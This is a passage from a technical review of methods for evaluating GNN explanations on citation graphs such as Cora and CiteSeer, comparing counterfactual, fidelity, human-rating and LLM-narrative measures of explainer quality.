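INDUCE scored low even though it can add links. A cleaner test of additions is to vary how much of the edit budget each one uses in ATEX-CF. When an addition used as much as a deletion, the method changed 69% of predictions. When a single addition would have exceeded the whole budget, so that the method could only delete links, it changed 43%.

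Other results for the same explainers are very different. In *A Comparative Study of Counterfactual Explainers for Graph Neural Networks*, CF-GNNExplainer changed every prediction it tried to change on Cora, editing 2.7 links on average, while CF² changed only 4%. That study trained its GNN on far more labels than usual, which may explain part of the difference. Even within Zhang and colleagues' paper, CF-GNNExplainer's validity on Cora is 49% in one test and 26% in the other (130 of 500 papers). Validity therefore depends heavily on the model and the search settings.

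The comparative study also measured minimality, the share of an edit's subsets that leave the prediction unchanged. A high score means that the edit contains few unnecessary changes. On Cora, CF-GNNExplainer scored 0.066 and CF² scored 0.098, so more than nine in ten subsets were enough to change the prediction. The score averages over all the edits that an explainer produced for a paper, including larger ones from early in the search, so the smallest edits may be better than the average. CF-GNNExplainer's edits lowered the predicted topic's probability by only 0.137 on average, so many of the predictions were probably already close to changing.

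Tan et al. report the main results for CiteSeer in *Learning and Evaluating Graph Neural Network Explanations*. CF² edited about 63 words on average, which is hard to see as a small change. Gem, which trains a network to generate explanations, changed 61% of predictions by deleting five links, the smallest share of the four explainers tested.

None of the three 2026 papers reports results on CiteSeer. Zhang and colleagues tested Cora and ogbn-arxiv. The comparative study tested Cora and PubMed, but it has no results on either for D4Explainer, its only node-classification method that can add links. De Sanctis and colleagues used no citation graph in their node-classification tests. The evidence that adding links helps on citation graphs therefore comes mostly from one paper, which also introduced the method that performed best.

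### Do edits that change predictions find planted answers?

CF² searches for explanations that are both necessary and sufficient. It minimises

$$\|M\|_1 + \|F\|_1 + \lambda\big(\alpha L_f + (1-\alpha) L_c\big)$$

where $M$ and $F$ are masks over links and features, and the first two terms measure their size. $L_f$ is a penalty that applies unless the original topic leads by at least 0.5 in probability when the model sees only the explanation. $L_c$ applies unless another topic leads by the same margin after deletion. Tan et al. set $\alpha$ to 0.6, giving slightly more weight to preserving the prediction.

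To test whether their probabilities of necessity and sufficiency agree with known answers, they ranked four explainers by the harmonic mean of the two probabilities, and again by F1 against the known answers. The two rankings matched perfectly on two artificial graphs and on a set of molecules where a particular group of atoms is the accepted cause of the label.

Tan et al. tested only the combined score, but their tables make it possible to check each part separately. All figures below are percentages.

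| | BA-Shapes, necessity | BA-Shapes, sufficiency | BA-Shapes, F1 | Molecules, necessity | Molecules, sufficiency | Molecules, F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CF² | 76.7 | 68.2 | 66.6 | 97.4 | 100.0 | 72.6 |
| GNNExplainer | 72.2 | 45.6 | 60.1 | 71.8 | 97.4 | 68.9 |
| Gem | 61.4 | 52.3 | 64.2 | 83.0 | 76.4 | 54.7 |
| CF-GNNExplainer | 75.3 | 41.1 | 56.8 | 96.3 | 7.5 | 47.4 |

Sufficiency alone gives the same ranking as F1 on both datasets. Necessity, the score for changing predictions, puts CF² first but ranks the other three explainers in the reverse of their F1 order. On the third dataset, Tree-Cycles, all four explainers have a necessity of 100%, although their F1 scores range from 57% to 76%. Sufficiency again matches the F1 ranking. Necessity therefore contributes nothing to the agreement that Tan et al. found. Four explainers are too few to establish a general rule, but this result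 counts against using validity as a stand-in for ground truth.

The likely reason is that an edit can break a pattern without identifying all of it. For example, removing one link breaks a ring. On Tree-Cycles, 87% of the links that CF-GNNExplainer selected belonged to the planted ring, but it found only 47% of the ring's links. Those deletions correctly show how to change the prediction, but they leave out about half of the pattern behind the node's class.

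### Two edits that suggest different reasons

In the four-paper chain A–B–C–D, the same prediction can have several counterfactual explanations. A and D contain the word "neuron", B and C contain "chromosome", and the model assigns A to Genetic Algorithms. The table shows A's scores after three edits, each changing one link, with the GCN's weights for the remaining links recomputed.

| Edit | Neural Networks | Genetic Algorithms |
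|---|---|---|
| None | 0.417 | 0.476 |
| Delete A–B | 1.000 | 0.000 |
| Add A–D | 0.556 | 0.444 |
| Add B–D | 0.477 | 0.367 |

All three edits change the prediction to Neural Networks and have size one, so neither validity nor edit size distinguishes them. Deleting A–B suggests the model predicted Genetic Algorithms because A is linked to a paper about chromosomes. Adding A–D suggests it did so because A has no link to another paper about neurons.

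Only the first edit identifies something that supported the original prediction. D was outside A's neighbourhood, so its word had no influence on A's scores. Adding the link brings new evidence into the neighbourhood. This correctly shows how the model would behave with the link, but D was not part of the reason for the original prediction.

Even the deletion is an incomplete explanation, because it identifies only B. The original prediction needed both B's and C's words, and deleting the edge A–B removes the influence of both at once.

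Zhang and colleagues assume in their theory that there is only one smallest edit. If there are several, they suggest choosing the first in lexicographic order. In Cora, the explanation would then depend on how the papers are numbered. Listing all the smallest edits would be more informative, and in the chain it would take only a few runs.

In an example from Cora, ATEX-CF deletes the link between papers 1978 and 1306 and adds one between papers 1978 and 190. The deletion points to existing evidence, while the addition introduces new evidence, so measuring validity and edit size scores two different kinds of claim as one explanation.

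The same ambiguity makes it hard to tell an explanation from an attack. Lucic and colleagues distinguish them by intent, since an attack is meant to fool the model. They also argue that their edits are informative because they fall inside the planted patterns. Cora has no planted patterns, so the second argument doesn't apply there. A small edit may reveal what the model normally relies on, or it may exploit a weakness that rarely matters for real papers.

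### Could the edited citation record exist?

A published paper's reference list is fixed, so any edit to it describes a hypothetical paper. It is easy to imagine the paper without one of its citations, but an added citation is believable only if it points to a paper that already existed and that the researchers might plausibly have cited.

Zhang and colleagues recognise that an old article cannot cite a newer one, but their plausibility score doesn't take dates into account. It penalises changes in the number of links each paper has and in how closely its neighbours are linked to one another. With their default settings, adding or deleting a link between two papers that have four links each scores about 0.71 if the second measure doesn't change. The score is the same whether or not the papers are on related topics.

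Cora's standard files contain no publication dates, so a researcher would have to get them elsewhere. Dates alone would rule out few edits, because the usual version of the graph ignores the direction of citations, and a new link between two papers can nearly always mean that the newer one cites the older one. But if the target is the older paper, the edit describes a citation that other researchers might have made later, since the target could not have cited the newer paper.

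De Sanctis and colleagues acknowledge that XPlore's edited graphs can still be unlike the training data. A prediction may change for that reason, even if every added citation would have been possible.

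## Can people judge explanations on these graphs?

The tests described so far need only a program and a trained model. None of them shows whether an explanation makes sense to a reader, and the usual Cora and CiteSeer files make that hard to find out. An explainer may report that a prediction depended on word 507, but the files number the words without listing them, so a reader can't look up word 507. The earlier tests didn't need the list because a program can delete or randomise column 507 without knowing the word.

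### Getting the words back

In *Natural Language Counterfactual Explanations for Graphs Using Large Language Models* (2024), Giorgi, Campagnano and colleagues rebuilt the word lists for both graphs by following the original instructions for extracting features. They report no check that each rebuilt word belongs to its numbered column. A mistake would be easy to miss, because almost any word in the vocabulary could plausibly appear in a computer science paper. Comparing the words for a few dozen columns with the text of the papers those columns mark would show whether the words match their columns.

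Newer versions of the datasets include titles and abstracts. *TAGLAS* (2024), a collection of graphs with text, describes a version of Cora that is the usual size, but whose text researchers gathered again because the original was hard to retrieve. This version doesn't use the standard test set because its papers are hard to match to the old ones. A reader therefore can't easily use the new abstracts to judge an explanation from an older study. *TAGLAS* also describes linked papers as "cited together by other papers", although a link in Cora means that one paper cites the other. A language model given this description could explain the links wrongly.

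CiteSeer's text is incomplete. *LLM-Powered Text-Attributed Graph Anomaly Detection via Retrieval-Augmented Reasoning* (2025) gives 3,186 papers for the text version, 126 fewer than the 3,312 in the original. *GraphText* (2023) lists 3,327 for both versions, but its training, validation and test sets for the text version add up to 3,186.

### What a judge would have to know

Even with the text available, a judge has to decide which citations indicate a paper's topic. Researchers cite papers for background, for a method or to disagree with them, and the cited papers may be on other topics.

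*GraphNarrator* (Pan, Xiong and colleagues, 2024) includes in its prompt a sample explanation for a Cora paper on evaluating influence diagrams, labelled Probabilistic Methods. One of that paper's neighbours is about decision problems in which an agent sees only part of its surroundings. The explanation treats the six papers around that neighbour as less relevant because they lack important keywords. But one of the six has "discrete Bayesian models" in its title, which a machine learning researcher would recognise as a probabilistic method.

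The judge also has to know how the people who labelled Cora used its seven topics. *Exploring the Potential of Large Language Models (LLMs) in Learning on Graphs* (2023) found that some of the topics that language models chose on Cora and CiteSeer were reasonable even though they didn't match the official labels. In one case the official label was Reinforcement Learning, but Neural Networks also fitted the text. An expert could reject a sensible explanation just because they would have given the paper a different label.

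In other cases the judgement is too easy. According to *Dimensional Reweighting Graph Convolutional Networks* (2019), 42.3% of Cora's papers and 61.8% of CiteSeer's have their own label among their word features. An explainer that highlights "reinforcement" in a paper on reinforcement learning will look right whether or not the model used the word.

A language model would be a cheaper judge than an expert, but it can repeat the same mistake many times. *Where LLM Annotators Fail* (2026) reports that a language model did not correctly label any paper in a Cora cluster where 96% of the papers were on one topic. Its labels almost all matched those of neighbouring papers, so a consistency check would not have exposed the error.

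### Matching a person's reasons

Even an ideal judge can measure only plausibility, which is how well an explanation matches the reasons a person would give. Faithfulness depends on what the model used. In the four-paper chain, the person's reason was "neuron" and the model's was "chromosome". Adding a second model that does use "neuron" gives four possible cases:

| Model relied on | Explainer highlights | Matches the person's reason | Correct about the model |
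|---|---|---|---|
| neuron | neuron | Yes | Yes |
| neuron | chromosome | No | No |
| chromosome | chromosome | No | Yes |
| chromosome | neuron | Yes | No |

A mismatch can mean that the explainer is wrong or that the model relies on unusual evidence, and the score doesn't distinguish between the two. In the last row, the model's unusual evidence and the explainer's error cancel out and produce a perfect match. *BAGEL* concludes that a loss of plausibility can't be divided between the model and the explainer. That is true of the score alone, but if other tests have already shown that an explanation is faithful, a low plausibility score can be attributed to the model.

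*BAGEL* measured plausibility on film reviews because existing graph datasets had no human reasons for comparison. In the review data, people had marked the words that showed whether a critic liked the film, an average of about 165 words per review. The researchers turned each review into a graph and trained GNNs to classify it as positive or negative. Most readers can mark such words, but Cora would need specialists. The reviews have no citations, so the results don't measure how well explainers choose between cited papers.

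The same reviews were also used to test faithfulness, so we can compare it with agreement with people's markings. In the table, the area score measures how highly an explainer ranks the words that people marked, and F1 measures the overlap between those words and the ones the explainer scores above its mean. The last two columns give the average fall in the predicted label's probability when the top-ranked parts are deleted (higher is better) and when only those parts are kept (lower is better). All the figures are for the GCN.

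| Explainer | Match with people, area | Match with people, F1 | Fall after deletion | Fall after keeping |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM | 0.67 | 0.34 | 0.29 | 0.02 |
| Class activation mapping | 0.54 | 0.61 | 0.01 | 0.41 |
| GNNExplainer | 0.46 | 0.54 | −0.01 | 0.56 |
| Gradient | 0.44 | 0.52 | 0.39 | 0.02 |
| Gradient × input | 0.39 | 0.51 | 0.36 | 0.07 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.37 | 0.49 | 0.38 | 0.11 |

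Class activation mapping agrees best with people, as measured by F1, but it is one of the two least faithful explainers in the table. Deleting the words it ranks highest hardly affects the prediction. The gradient method agrees less with people but does far better on both tests of faithfulness to the model.

Grad-CAM comes first on one measure of agreement and last on the other, so the cut-off matters a great deal. Its area score is 0.67 for all four kinds of GNN the researchers tested, which is odd for a measure they intended as a test of the GNN's reasoning.

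### Can a language model describe an edit correctly?

Giorgi and colleagues needed readable words because they wanted a language model to put counterfactual explanations into plain English. They used two explainers, one that deletes links and one that changes word features. They gave the language model the graph before and after the edit, and background on the dataset. They then had it fill in a form and explain why the topic changed.

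They scored six items on the form: the target paper, its new topic, its words before and after the edit, and its neighbours before and after. An item counted only if it was exactly right. The table shows how often five sizes of Qwen2.5, an open-weight language model, named the correct target paper.

| Parameters | Cora, words edited | Cora, links edited | CiteSeer, words edited | CiteSeer, links edited |
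|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 billion | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| 1.5 billion | 4.8% | 5.3% | 27.3% | 0.0% |
| 3 billion | 39.1% | 23.7% | 48.8% | 38.5% |
| 7 billion | 29.2% | 17.1% | 45.0% | 38.5% |
| 14 billion | 72.0% | 61.8% | 87.9% | 61.5% |

The largest model was clearly the best, but the 7-billion-parameter model never beat the 3-billion one at this task. When listing the target's neighbours after a word edit on Cora, it got 0.7% correct, against 25.8% for the 3-billion model. Some samples also seem small. Every score for link edits on CiteSeer is a multiple of 1/26, apart from rounding, which suggests that only 26 papers were involved.

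The prompt contains all six answers, so the form tests whether a language model can copy information from a description of a graph. Current models are much stronger and would probably make far fewer mistakes. Even if every answer were correct, the explanation would remain unchecked, because the form has no item on the model's account of why the neighbours mattered.

Giorgi and colleagues then asked people to rate the 14-billion model's explanations on Cora from 1 to 5. The researchers included only explanations with at least five of the six items correct, so the ratings cover only the model's more accurate explanations. They don't say how many people took part. Explanations of word edits averaged 4.28 for clarity, and explanations of link edits averaged 2.87.

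For one question, raters scored how clearly the explanation described the link changes that led to the new topic. Explanations of word edits got the higher rating here too, 3.56 against 2.90, although those edits change no links. Some raters may have rewarded these explanations for correctly stating that the links stayed the same. It is at least as likely that they were easier to read, which raised their ratings on every question.

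### Ratings against GNNExplainer

Baghershahi and colleagues introduced GSPELL in an August 2025 paper and compared it with GNNExplainer on Cora. GSPELL converts the GNN's internal representations of papers into input for a language model. The language model also receives the predicted topic and classifies each paper in the neighbourhood as supporting that topic or not.

The human test used ten Cora articles drawn at random. One expert, an author of the paper, rated the GSPELL and GNNExplainer explanations of each article from 1 to 5 without knowing which method had produced which. GSPELL averaged 3.2 for understandability and GNNExplainer 2.9. An earlier version of the paper gives a spread of ±0.8 for both averages, but the current version gives ±1.45 for GSPELL and ±1.23 for GNNExplainer.

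A gap of 0.3 over ten articles is three rating points in total. If the spreads are standard deviations and the two sets of ratings are treated as independent, the current figures give the gap a standard error of about 0.6, twice the gap. The result is compatible with no difference, or with a modest one in either direction. One expert's ratings also can't show whether other experts would agree. According to the setup, three experts received the definitions in advance, but only one reviewed Cora.

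Fluent text may have had nothing to do with the gap. In the described setup, the expert received the article, its predicted topic and two subgraphs, each presented as a list of its papers' texts. GSPELL's explanations contain about two papers, which are easier to read than the 18 or so in GNNExplainer's. The difference in length could also have shown an author which list came from GSPELL.

GSPELL scored lower on faithfulness than a simpler baseline in which the language model received only words and nothing from inside the GNN. The baseline's explanations averaged 3.3 papers and preserved 94.5% of the GCN's predictions, while GSPELL's preserved 86.5%. On a graph as homophilic as Cora, a language model can preserve most predictions by choosing papers that sound relevant. Baghershahi and colleagues acknowledge that GSPELL's explanations may not reflect the true causes of a prediction.

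### Does fluent text raise ratings by itself?

The clearest evidence comes from two other graphs, one of basketball players and one of films. In *GraphXAIN*, Cedro and Martens (2024) used GPT-4o to turn GNNExplainer's output into a short narrative. Twenty machine learning researchers and practitioners then rated the original output, the narrative and the two together on a scale from 1 to 5.

| | GNNExplainer alone | Narrative alone | Both together |
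|---|---|---|---|
| Understandable | 3.3 | 4.3 | 4.4 |
| Convincing | 3.2 | 3.8 | 4.1 |
| Increases trust in the prediction | 3.3 | 3.8 | 4.2 |
| Gives insight | 3.9 | 4.2 | 4.4 |

People found the narrative alone significantly more understandable and convincing than GNNExplainer's output, but its gains in trust and insight were not significant. Showing both together produced significant gains on all four measures. GPT-4o had no access to the GNN, so its text could not add evidence about how the GNN worked. The text therefore increased people's trust in the prediction without making the explanation more faithful.

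Some of that gain may be deserved, because a faithful explanation is of little use to someone who can't understand it. But the narratives also add reasons that GNNExplainer didn't give. One explains a basketball player's predicted high salary partly by saying that playing many games signals competence, when GNNExplainer had only marked the number of games as important. Cedro and Martens expect that players' real names would improve the narratives, because the language model could add information about each player. Titles could have the same effect on Cora, where the language model could add why a famous paper matters even though the GCN's input contains only words and links.

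Pan and colleagues come closest to testing this question on Cora. They explained a GNN that classifies papers from their text. They computed which words mattered most to the GNN and had a language model write explanations from those scores. They then trained the language model further on the explanations that did best on three automatic measures, two of faithfulness and one of brevity. Finally, they trained a smaller model to produce similar explanations from only the papers' text and the predicted topic.

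The GraphNarrator study compared its system with GPT-4o and with SMV, which puts importance scores into words. GPT-4o received the text and the predicted topic but had no training on the GNN being explained. Three annotators with a background in computational linguistics rated 50 explanations from each method on a scale from 1 to 7.

| Cora | Topic can be inferred | Link to important words | Easy to understand | Insight into the decision |
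|---|---|---|---|---|
| GraphNarrator | 0.97 | 0.418 | 4.8 | 4.6 |
| GPT-4o | 0.95 | 0.414 | 4.7 | 4.0 |
| SMV | 0.88 | 0.359 | 4.2 | 5.2 |

The first two columns are automatic measures of faithfulness. The first is how often the predicted topic can be inferred from the explanation, and the second is how much the explanation helps a language model guess the 10% of words that mattered most to the GNN. GPT-4o nearly matched GraphNarrator on both with no information about the GNN except its prediction. When Pan and colleagues left the importance scores out of GraphNarrator, the first measure stayed at 0.97 and the second fell only to 0.402. They attribute GraphNarrator's small lead on Cora to the poor quality of the dataset's scanned text. Another likely reason is that anyone who knows a paper's predicted topic can guess many of the words that matter.

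The annotators found SMV the hardest to understand but the most insightful about the decision, so they did not simply favor the explanations that were easiest to understand. However, they had no way to check whether what seemed insightful matched how the GNN made its decision.

In one example from a graph of history books, the GNN had assigned a book about Cambodia to the category Europe. GraphNarrator's explanation presents "cambodia" and "translation" as signs of a context relevant to Europe, and concludes that key terms support the classification. A reader looking for the GNN's mistakes would do better with a bare list of words, because the list would look wrong.

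A better study would ask people to predict what the model does instead of rating the text. A researcher could show them an explanation of a GCN's prediction on Cora, remove one citation, and ask whether the predicted topic will change. Running the GCN again gives the correct answer. A control group could read equally fluent text from a language model given only the abstracts and the predicted topic. If both groups predicted equally well, the explanations would have provided no more useful information about the GCN than the control text, however highly readers rated them.

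## Why do the measures disagree about the best explainer?

Zorro, GNNExplainer, Saliency and integrated gradients have each come first in a published test that included Cora. The table collects the main results. "Plain gradient" is the simple rate of change, which Amara et al. and Nerini et al. call Saliency.

| Study | Test and data | Parts ranked | Best | GNNExplainer | Plain gradient |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
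| Funke and colleagues | RDT-Fidelity, masks as returned, Cora | Papers and words | Zorro, 0.97 | 0.71 | 0.15, same as an empty explanation |
| Funke and colleagues | RDT-Fidelity, top half of each soft mask, Cora | Papers and words | Zorro, 0.97 | 0.86 | 0.89 |
| Funke and colleagues | Retraining on the top words, Cora | Words | Zorro | Poor | Better than GNNExplainer |
| *BAGEL* | Share of decoys found, Cora | Papers | GNNExplainer | 0.84 | 0.46 |
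| Amara and colleagues | Characterization score, average of ten real graphs | Edges | Saliency | Lower | First |
| Amara and colleagues | Match with planted patterns, artificial graphs | Edges | PageRank | Lower | Among the lowest |
| Nerini and colleagues | Pertinence, average of Cora and two other graphs | Features | Input×Gradient and integrated gradients, 0.94 | 0.90 | 0.61 |
| Nerini and colleagues | Pertinence, same three graphs | Edges | Integrated gradients, 0.87 | 0.54 | 0.68 |

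The plain gradient does no better than an empty explanation in one test and ranks first in another. GNNExplainer finds most of the decoys, but a new GCN trained only on its top words performs poorly.

Some of these results don't conflict, because they concern different data or different parts of the input. Saliency ranks first for edges, on average over ten graphs that include Cora and CiteSeer. The tie with an empty explanation is for papers and words on those two graphs alone, so both results could be true of the same GCN. The pertinence scores are averages over three graphs, so they can't settle a dispute about Cora either.

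"Gradient method" is also too broad a label. *BAGEL* extended the RDT-Fidelity test to two more of them. On Cora, integrated gradients scored 0.45 and SmoothGrad 0.44, three times the plain gradient's 0.15. (The scores for the older methods match those of Funke and colleagues to the second decimal, and the same four people wrote both papers, so this is not an independent replication.)

Integrated gradients got 0.45 on RDT-Fidelity with soft masks and gradient × input got 0.15, probably because integrated gradients produced larger importance scores. This measure depends on the size of the scores as well as their order. The two methods tied in the decoy test on Cora and in Nerini and colleagues' feature test, where only the order matters, so the gap may have little to do with which words the methods prefer.

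### Words, papers and links

Funke and colleagues randomise words but keep every link, while Amara and colleagues delete links but keep every word. An empty explanation scores very differently on the two tests. On Cora, an explanation with no papers or words preserves 15% of the GCN's predictions. An explanation with no links still leaves the target paper its own words, which preserved 77.5% of predictions on Baghershahi and colleagues' version of Cora. An edge explainer can therefore do well when only its chosen links are kept, even if none of them are useful, and most explainers in Amara and colleagues' comparison did well on this test.

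Converting scores between papers and links also affects the rankings. When an explainer scores papers, Amara and colleagues give each link the average score of the two papers it joins. In the four-paper chain, the plain gradient for "chromosome" is 0.417 at A, 0.340 at B, 0.136 at C and zero at D. The link scores are therefore 0.38 for A–B, 0.24 for B–C and 0.07 for C–D. With gradient × input, A's score drops to zero because A lacks the word, and A–B falls to 0.17, below B–C. But A–B is the more important link, since everything from B and C reaches A through it.

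The plain gradient gets this right partly because its score is high at the target, and averaging raises the scores of the target's links. The distance baseline favours the same links and also did well at deletion. Saliency may have done well at deletion partly because it also favours nearby links.

*BAGEL* converts edge scores into paper scores by splitting each edge's score equally between the two papers it links. This favours direct neighbours even if GNNExplainer scores every edge the same. All of a direct neighbour's links lie inside a two-layer neighbourhood, so it receives a share of every link's score, while a paper two steps away may have only one link inside. If every edge scores 0.5, a direct neighbour with five links gets 1.25, and a paper two steps away with one link inside gets 0.25.

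Every decoy is a direct neighbour, so the conversion alone could raise the decoys in GNNExplainer's ranking. That would explain why the method found 84% of them even though its edge rankings are close to random in Nerini and colleagues' test. Gradient methods score papers directly, so the conversion does not affect their rankings.

GNNExplainer's two results for words need another explanation. The retraining test uses one combined list of words for the whole graph, whereas pertinence tests the order separately for each target. A word that matters a lot to a few papers can rank high for them but low in the combined list. The two tests also used different data, so this explanation is a guess until someone runs both on the same Cora masks.

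### Keeping and deleting

Funke and colleagues provide a cleaner comparison in an appendix, where they score the same hard masks on the same 300 Cora papers with the same GCN. The sizes below are effective numbers, calculated from the average entropy of the masks. The last column is the average fall in the predicted topic's probability after deleting the explanation.

| Hard mask | Words | Papers | RDT-Fidelity | Fall after deletion |
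|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient, top half | 716 | 10 | 0.89 | 0.53 |
| GNNExplainer, top half | 716 | 9 | 0.86 | 0.64 |
| Gradient, top 30% | 430 | 6 | 0.80 | 0.35 |
| GNNExplainer, top 30% | 430 | 7 | 0.72 | 0.56 |
| Gradient, scores above 0.01 | 98 | 17 | 0.89 | 0.68 |
| GNNExplainer, scores above 0.01 | 1,433 | 14 | 0.98 | 0.72 |
| PGM-Explainer | 1,433 | 8 | 0.84 | 0.26 |
| Zorro (98% threshold) | 15 | 5 | 0.97 | 0.35 |

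When the tests use the top half or top 30% of each method's ranked words, the gradient method scores better if those words are kept, and GNNExplainer scores better if they are deleted. The data, model and number of words are the same in both tests, so the different results come only from the choice of test.

The measures are likely to disagree when evidence is redundant, because one sufficient set can preserve a prediction, but changing the prediction usually requires deleting the redundant evidence too. Zorro stops selecting evidence once it has enough to preserve the prediction, so its deletion score is modest. Even so, deleting its 15 words in five papers lowers the probability as much as deleting the gradient method's 430 words in six.

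### What fills the gaps

The ranking also depends on what replaces the missing input. On Cora, the order of PGM-Explainer and GNNExplainer changes with the type of GNN, but only when zeros replace the missing input.

| Cora | PGM-Explainer, zeros | GNNExplainer, zeros | PGM-Explainer, random values | GNNExplainer, random values |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GCN | 0.89 | 0.89 | 0.84 | 0.71 |
| Graph attention network | 0.90 | 0.95 | 0.77 | 0.66 |
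| GIN | 0.64 | 0.83 | 0.60 | 0.52 |
| APPNP | 0.94 | 0.84 | 0.89 | 0.65 |

With random values, PGM-Explainer scores best on all four. This may be due more to the form of the masks than to their content. GNNExplainer returns a soft mask, so when zeros fill the gaps, a score of 0.6 reduces a word's value to 0.6, which the GNN may still be able to use. When random values fill the gaps, the mask adds noise to every entry, including the important ones. PGM-Explainer's hard mask leaves the selected papers unchanged in both tests.

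Amara and colleagues instead rescale each soft mask to lie between 0 and 1 and use the scores as edge weights, so a low score weakens a link without adding noise. In a preliminary analysis, they found that Saliency gave its ten edges almost equal scores close to the maximum, and they associate this with its good results. Such a soft mask behaves almost like a hard one. Funke and colleagues treat nearly equal scores as a fault because a reader can't tell what stands out. They are right about a mask over all 1,433 words, but equal scores do little harm in an explanation already cut to ten edges.

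### Turning soft masks into hard ones

The choice of cut-off alone can reverse a ranking. On Cora, GNNExplainer has higher RDT-Fidelity than the gradient method with soft masks, but lower RDT-Fidelity when only the top half or top 30% of scores are kept. If the researcher rescales each mask and keeps every score above 0.01, GNNExplainer leads again, by 0.09.

At that last cut-off, GNNExplainer scores 0.98, higher than Zorro's score, but only because the cut-off keeps nearly every word. The gradient method's result is more impressive, because about 98 words in 17 papers preserve as many predictions as its top 716 words in ten papers. This is much better evidence about the method than the 0.15 in the first table, although it still needs to be compared with a random baseline.

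The decoy test's results change just as much. On Cora, GNNExplainer has higher precision than the gradient method, 0.42 to 0.23, but this lead disappears with the above-average cut-off, which keeps nearly the whole neighbourhood for both methods. Such a cut-off would normally keep far less, so perhaps the program took the average over all of Cora, where most papers are outside the neighbourhood and score zero. Almost any paper inside the neighbourhood would then pass.

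### Ten edges in a seven-paper neighbourhood

An explanation limited to ten edges can include the whole median neighbourhood on CiteSeer, which may have only six links. If the program counts each direction separately, those six links make 12 edges and the explanation contains 83% of them. On Cora, the median neighbourhood has 19 papers and at least 18 links, so ten links can still be more than half of the total.

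When a neighbourhood is so small that every explainer returns all of it, the explainers tie, so only larger neighbourhoods can separate them. If the explainers tie on half the sampled papers, a 20-point difference on the other half shrinks to 10 points in the average.

Amara and colleagues also ran their explainers with limits of 1, 5, 15, 20, 25, 50 and 100 edges. For a paper with six links, a limit of five is hardly stricter than ten, so only the one-edge limit is useful.

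A large limit causes a second problem, because adding irrelevant edges to an explanation doesn't lower its fidelity+. *Reconsidering Faithfulness in Regular, Self-Explainable, and Domain Invariant GNNs* (Azzolin, Longa and colleagues, 2025) proves this for the usual deletion scores. Its example is a long chain of nodes and a one-layer GNN, which can use only the target's direct neighbour. Deleting that one link has the same effect on the prediction as deleting the entire chain, so a perfect explanation, containing only that link, gets the same score as one padded with the rest of the chain. Robust fidelity has the same flaw, because it removes each edge with the same probability however many others there are.

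Azzolin and colleagues suggest deleting a fixed number of edges from the explanation instead. Suppose three edges matter and the test deletes one edge of the explanation at random. If the explanation contains only those three, the test always deletes one that matters. If it also contains seven irrelevant edges, the chance is 30%. They tried this on a model that classifies artificial graphs and supplies its own explanations. When the explanations grew from the top 30% of edges to the top 90%, the new score fell from 54 to 34 out of 100, while robust fidelity+ rose from 18 to 21.

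Their remedy would need care on Cora, where a budget of one edge would miss evidence that interchangeable neighbours provide together.

### Which predictions count

The studies also tested explainers on different predictions. Funke and colleagues drew 300 papers at random from the whole graph, and Amara and colleagues used 100 test papers. The decoy test used only corrected mistakes, 79 papers for the GCN on Cora. An explainer could be the best for those 79 papers and mediocre for the rest.

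Explainers other than Saliency scored badly on wrong predictions in Amara and colleagues' study, partly because of how the scores that target the true topic are calculated. When the model classifies a Cora paper correctly, a change in its prediction to any of the other six topics counts towards fidelity+, but when the model is wrong, only a change to the true topic counts. The scores that target the model's own prediction don't have this problem, so they are better for comparing correct and wrong predictions.

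The share of predictions that are correct can also determine which explainer ranks first. For example, a hypothetical explainer A might score 0.7 on correct predictions and 0.2 on wrong ones, while explainer B scores 0.6 and 0.5. If 80% of predictions are correct, as on Cora, A has the higher average, 0.60 to 0.58. If 68% are correct, as on CiteSeer, B has the higher average, 0.57 to 0.54.

Even so, Amara and colleagues seem to go too far in calling pooled results "biased", since wrong predictions are as much a part of the model's behaviour as correct ones.

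### How much of a gap could be chance?

GNNExplainer's RDT-Fidelity of 0.71 on Cora comes from 300 papers. Treating each paper as an independent pass or fail, the 95% margin of error is

$$1.96\sqrt{\frac{0.71 \times 0.29}{300}} \approx 0.05$$

so the score for all of Cora's papers would probably be between 0.66 and 0.76. This is a cautious estimate in one respect. Each paper's score is an average over 100 random tables, and such averages vary less than passes and fails do.

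By the same reasoning, PGM-Explainer's lead of 0.13 over GNNExplainer is well beyond the margin for a difference, about 0.07. The gradient method's lead of 0.03 with the top half of each mask is within its margin of about 0.05. Comparing the two explainers paper by paper would be more precise, because both explained the same 300 papers, but that requires the individual scores.

The margin covers only the error from sampling papers, which may not be the largest source of error. It does not measure how the results would change if someone trained the GCN again. A second GCN with the same accuracy might rely on different words and neighbours, particularly on graphs with so much redundancy. The margin also leaves out the effects of the choice of training papers, the explainer's settings and any randomness in the explainer.

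The papers aren't fully independent either. The 300 neighbourhoods average about 41 papers each, for a total of more than 12,000 counting repeats, but there are only 2,708 different papers. Well-connected papers must appear in many of the neighbourhoods, so a quirk in how the model treats one of them can affect many scores.

Nerini and colleagues measured the explainer's own randomness by running each method repeatedly on the same input. Their stability score is 1 when the results are identical, and GNNExplainer got 0.97 for features and 0.96 for edges. But the score compares whole masks, not the order of their entries. If every word's mask value varied by about 4% around the same average, two runs with completely unrelated rankings would still get about 0.97. GNNExplainer's feature rankings are clearly better than random, so they can't be completely unrelated from run to run. Still, on masks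 as uniform as those Funke and colleagues found, a correlation between rankings would be a better test.

Amara and colleagues ran every experiment with five random seeds and found that the averages over ten graphs varied little. This is weak evidence that the ranking of explainers on Cora is stable. If the results for each graph varied independently and by similar amounts, the average would vary only about a third as much as the result for a single graph.

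### Other models and artificial graphs

The best explainer can also change with the GNN, as it did between GNNExplainer and PGM-Explainer above. Longa and colleagues found that an explainer's performance depended on the kind of GNN it explained. Their node-classification graphs were artificial, so the pattern may differ on Cora, but a result for a GCN still can't be assumed to hold for other GNNs.

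The largest reversal is in Amara and colleagues' study, where personalised PageRank led on the artificial graphs but Saliency led on the real ones. A change of measure can't explain PageRank's fall, because on the artificial graphs it had both the best characterization score and the best match with the planted patterns.

Funke and colleagues found the opposite pattern for gradient methods, but the two studies used different artificial graphs. In Amara and colleagues' graphs, every node has the same features, while BA-Community, which Funke and colleagues used, has features that indicate a node's community. Amara and colleagues suggest that gradient methods do best when features are meaningful, which fits both results on artificial graphs. On the real graphs, one study scored soft masks over papers and words and the other scored edges, so the disagreement there probably comes from the difference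 in tests.

### Could a better measure settle it?

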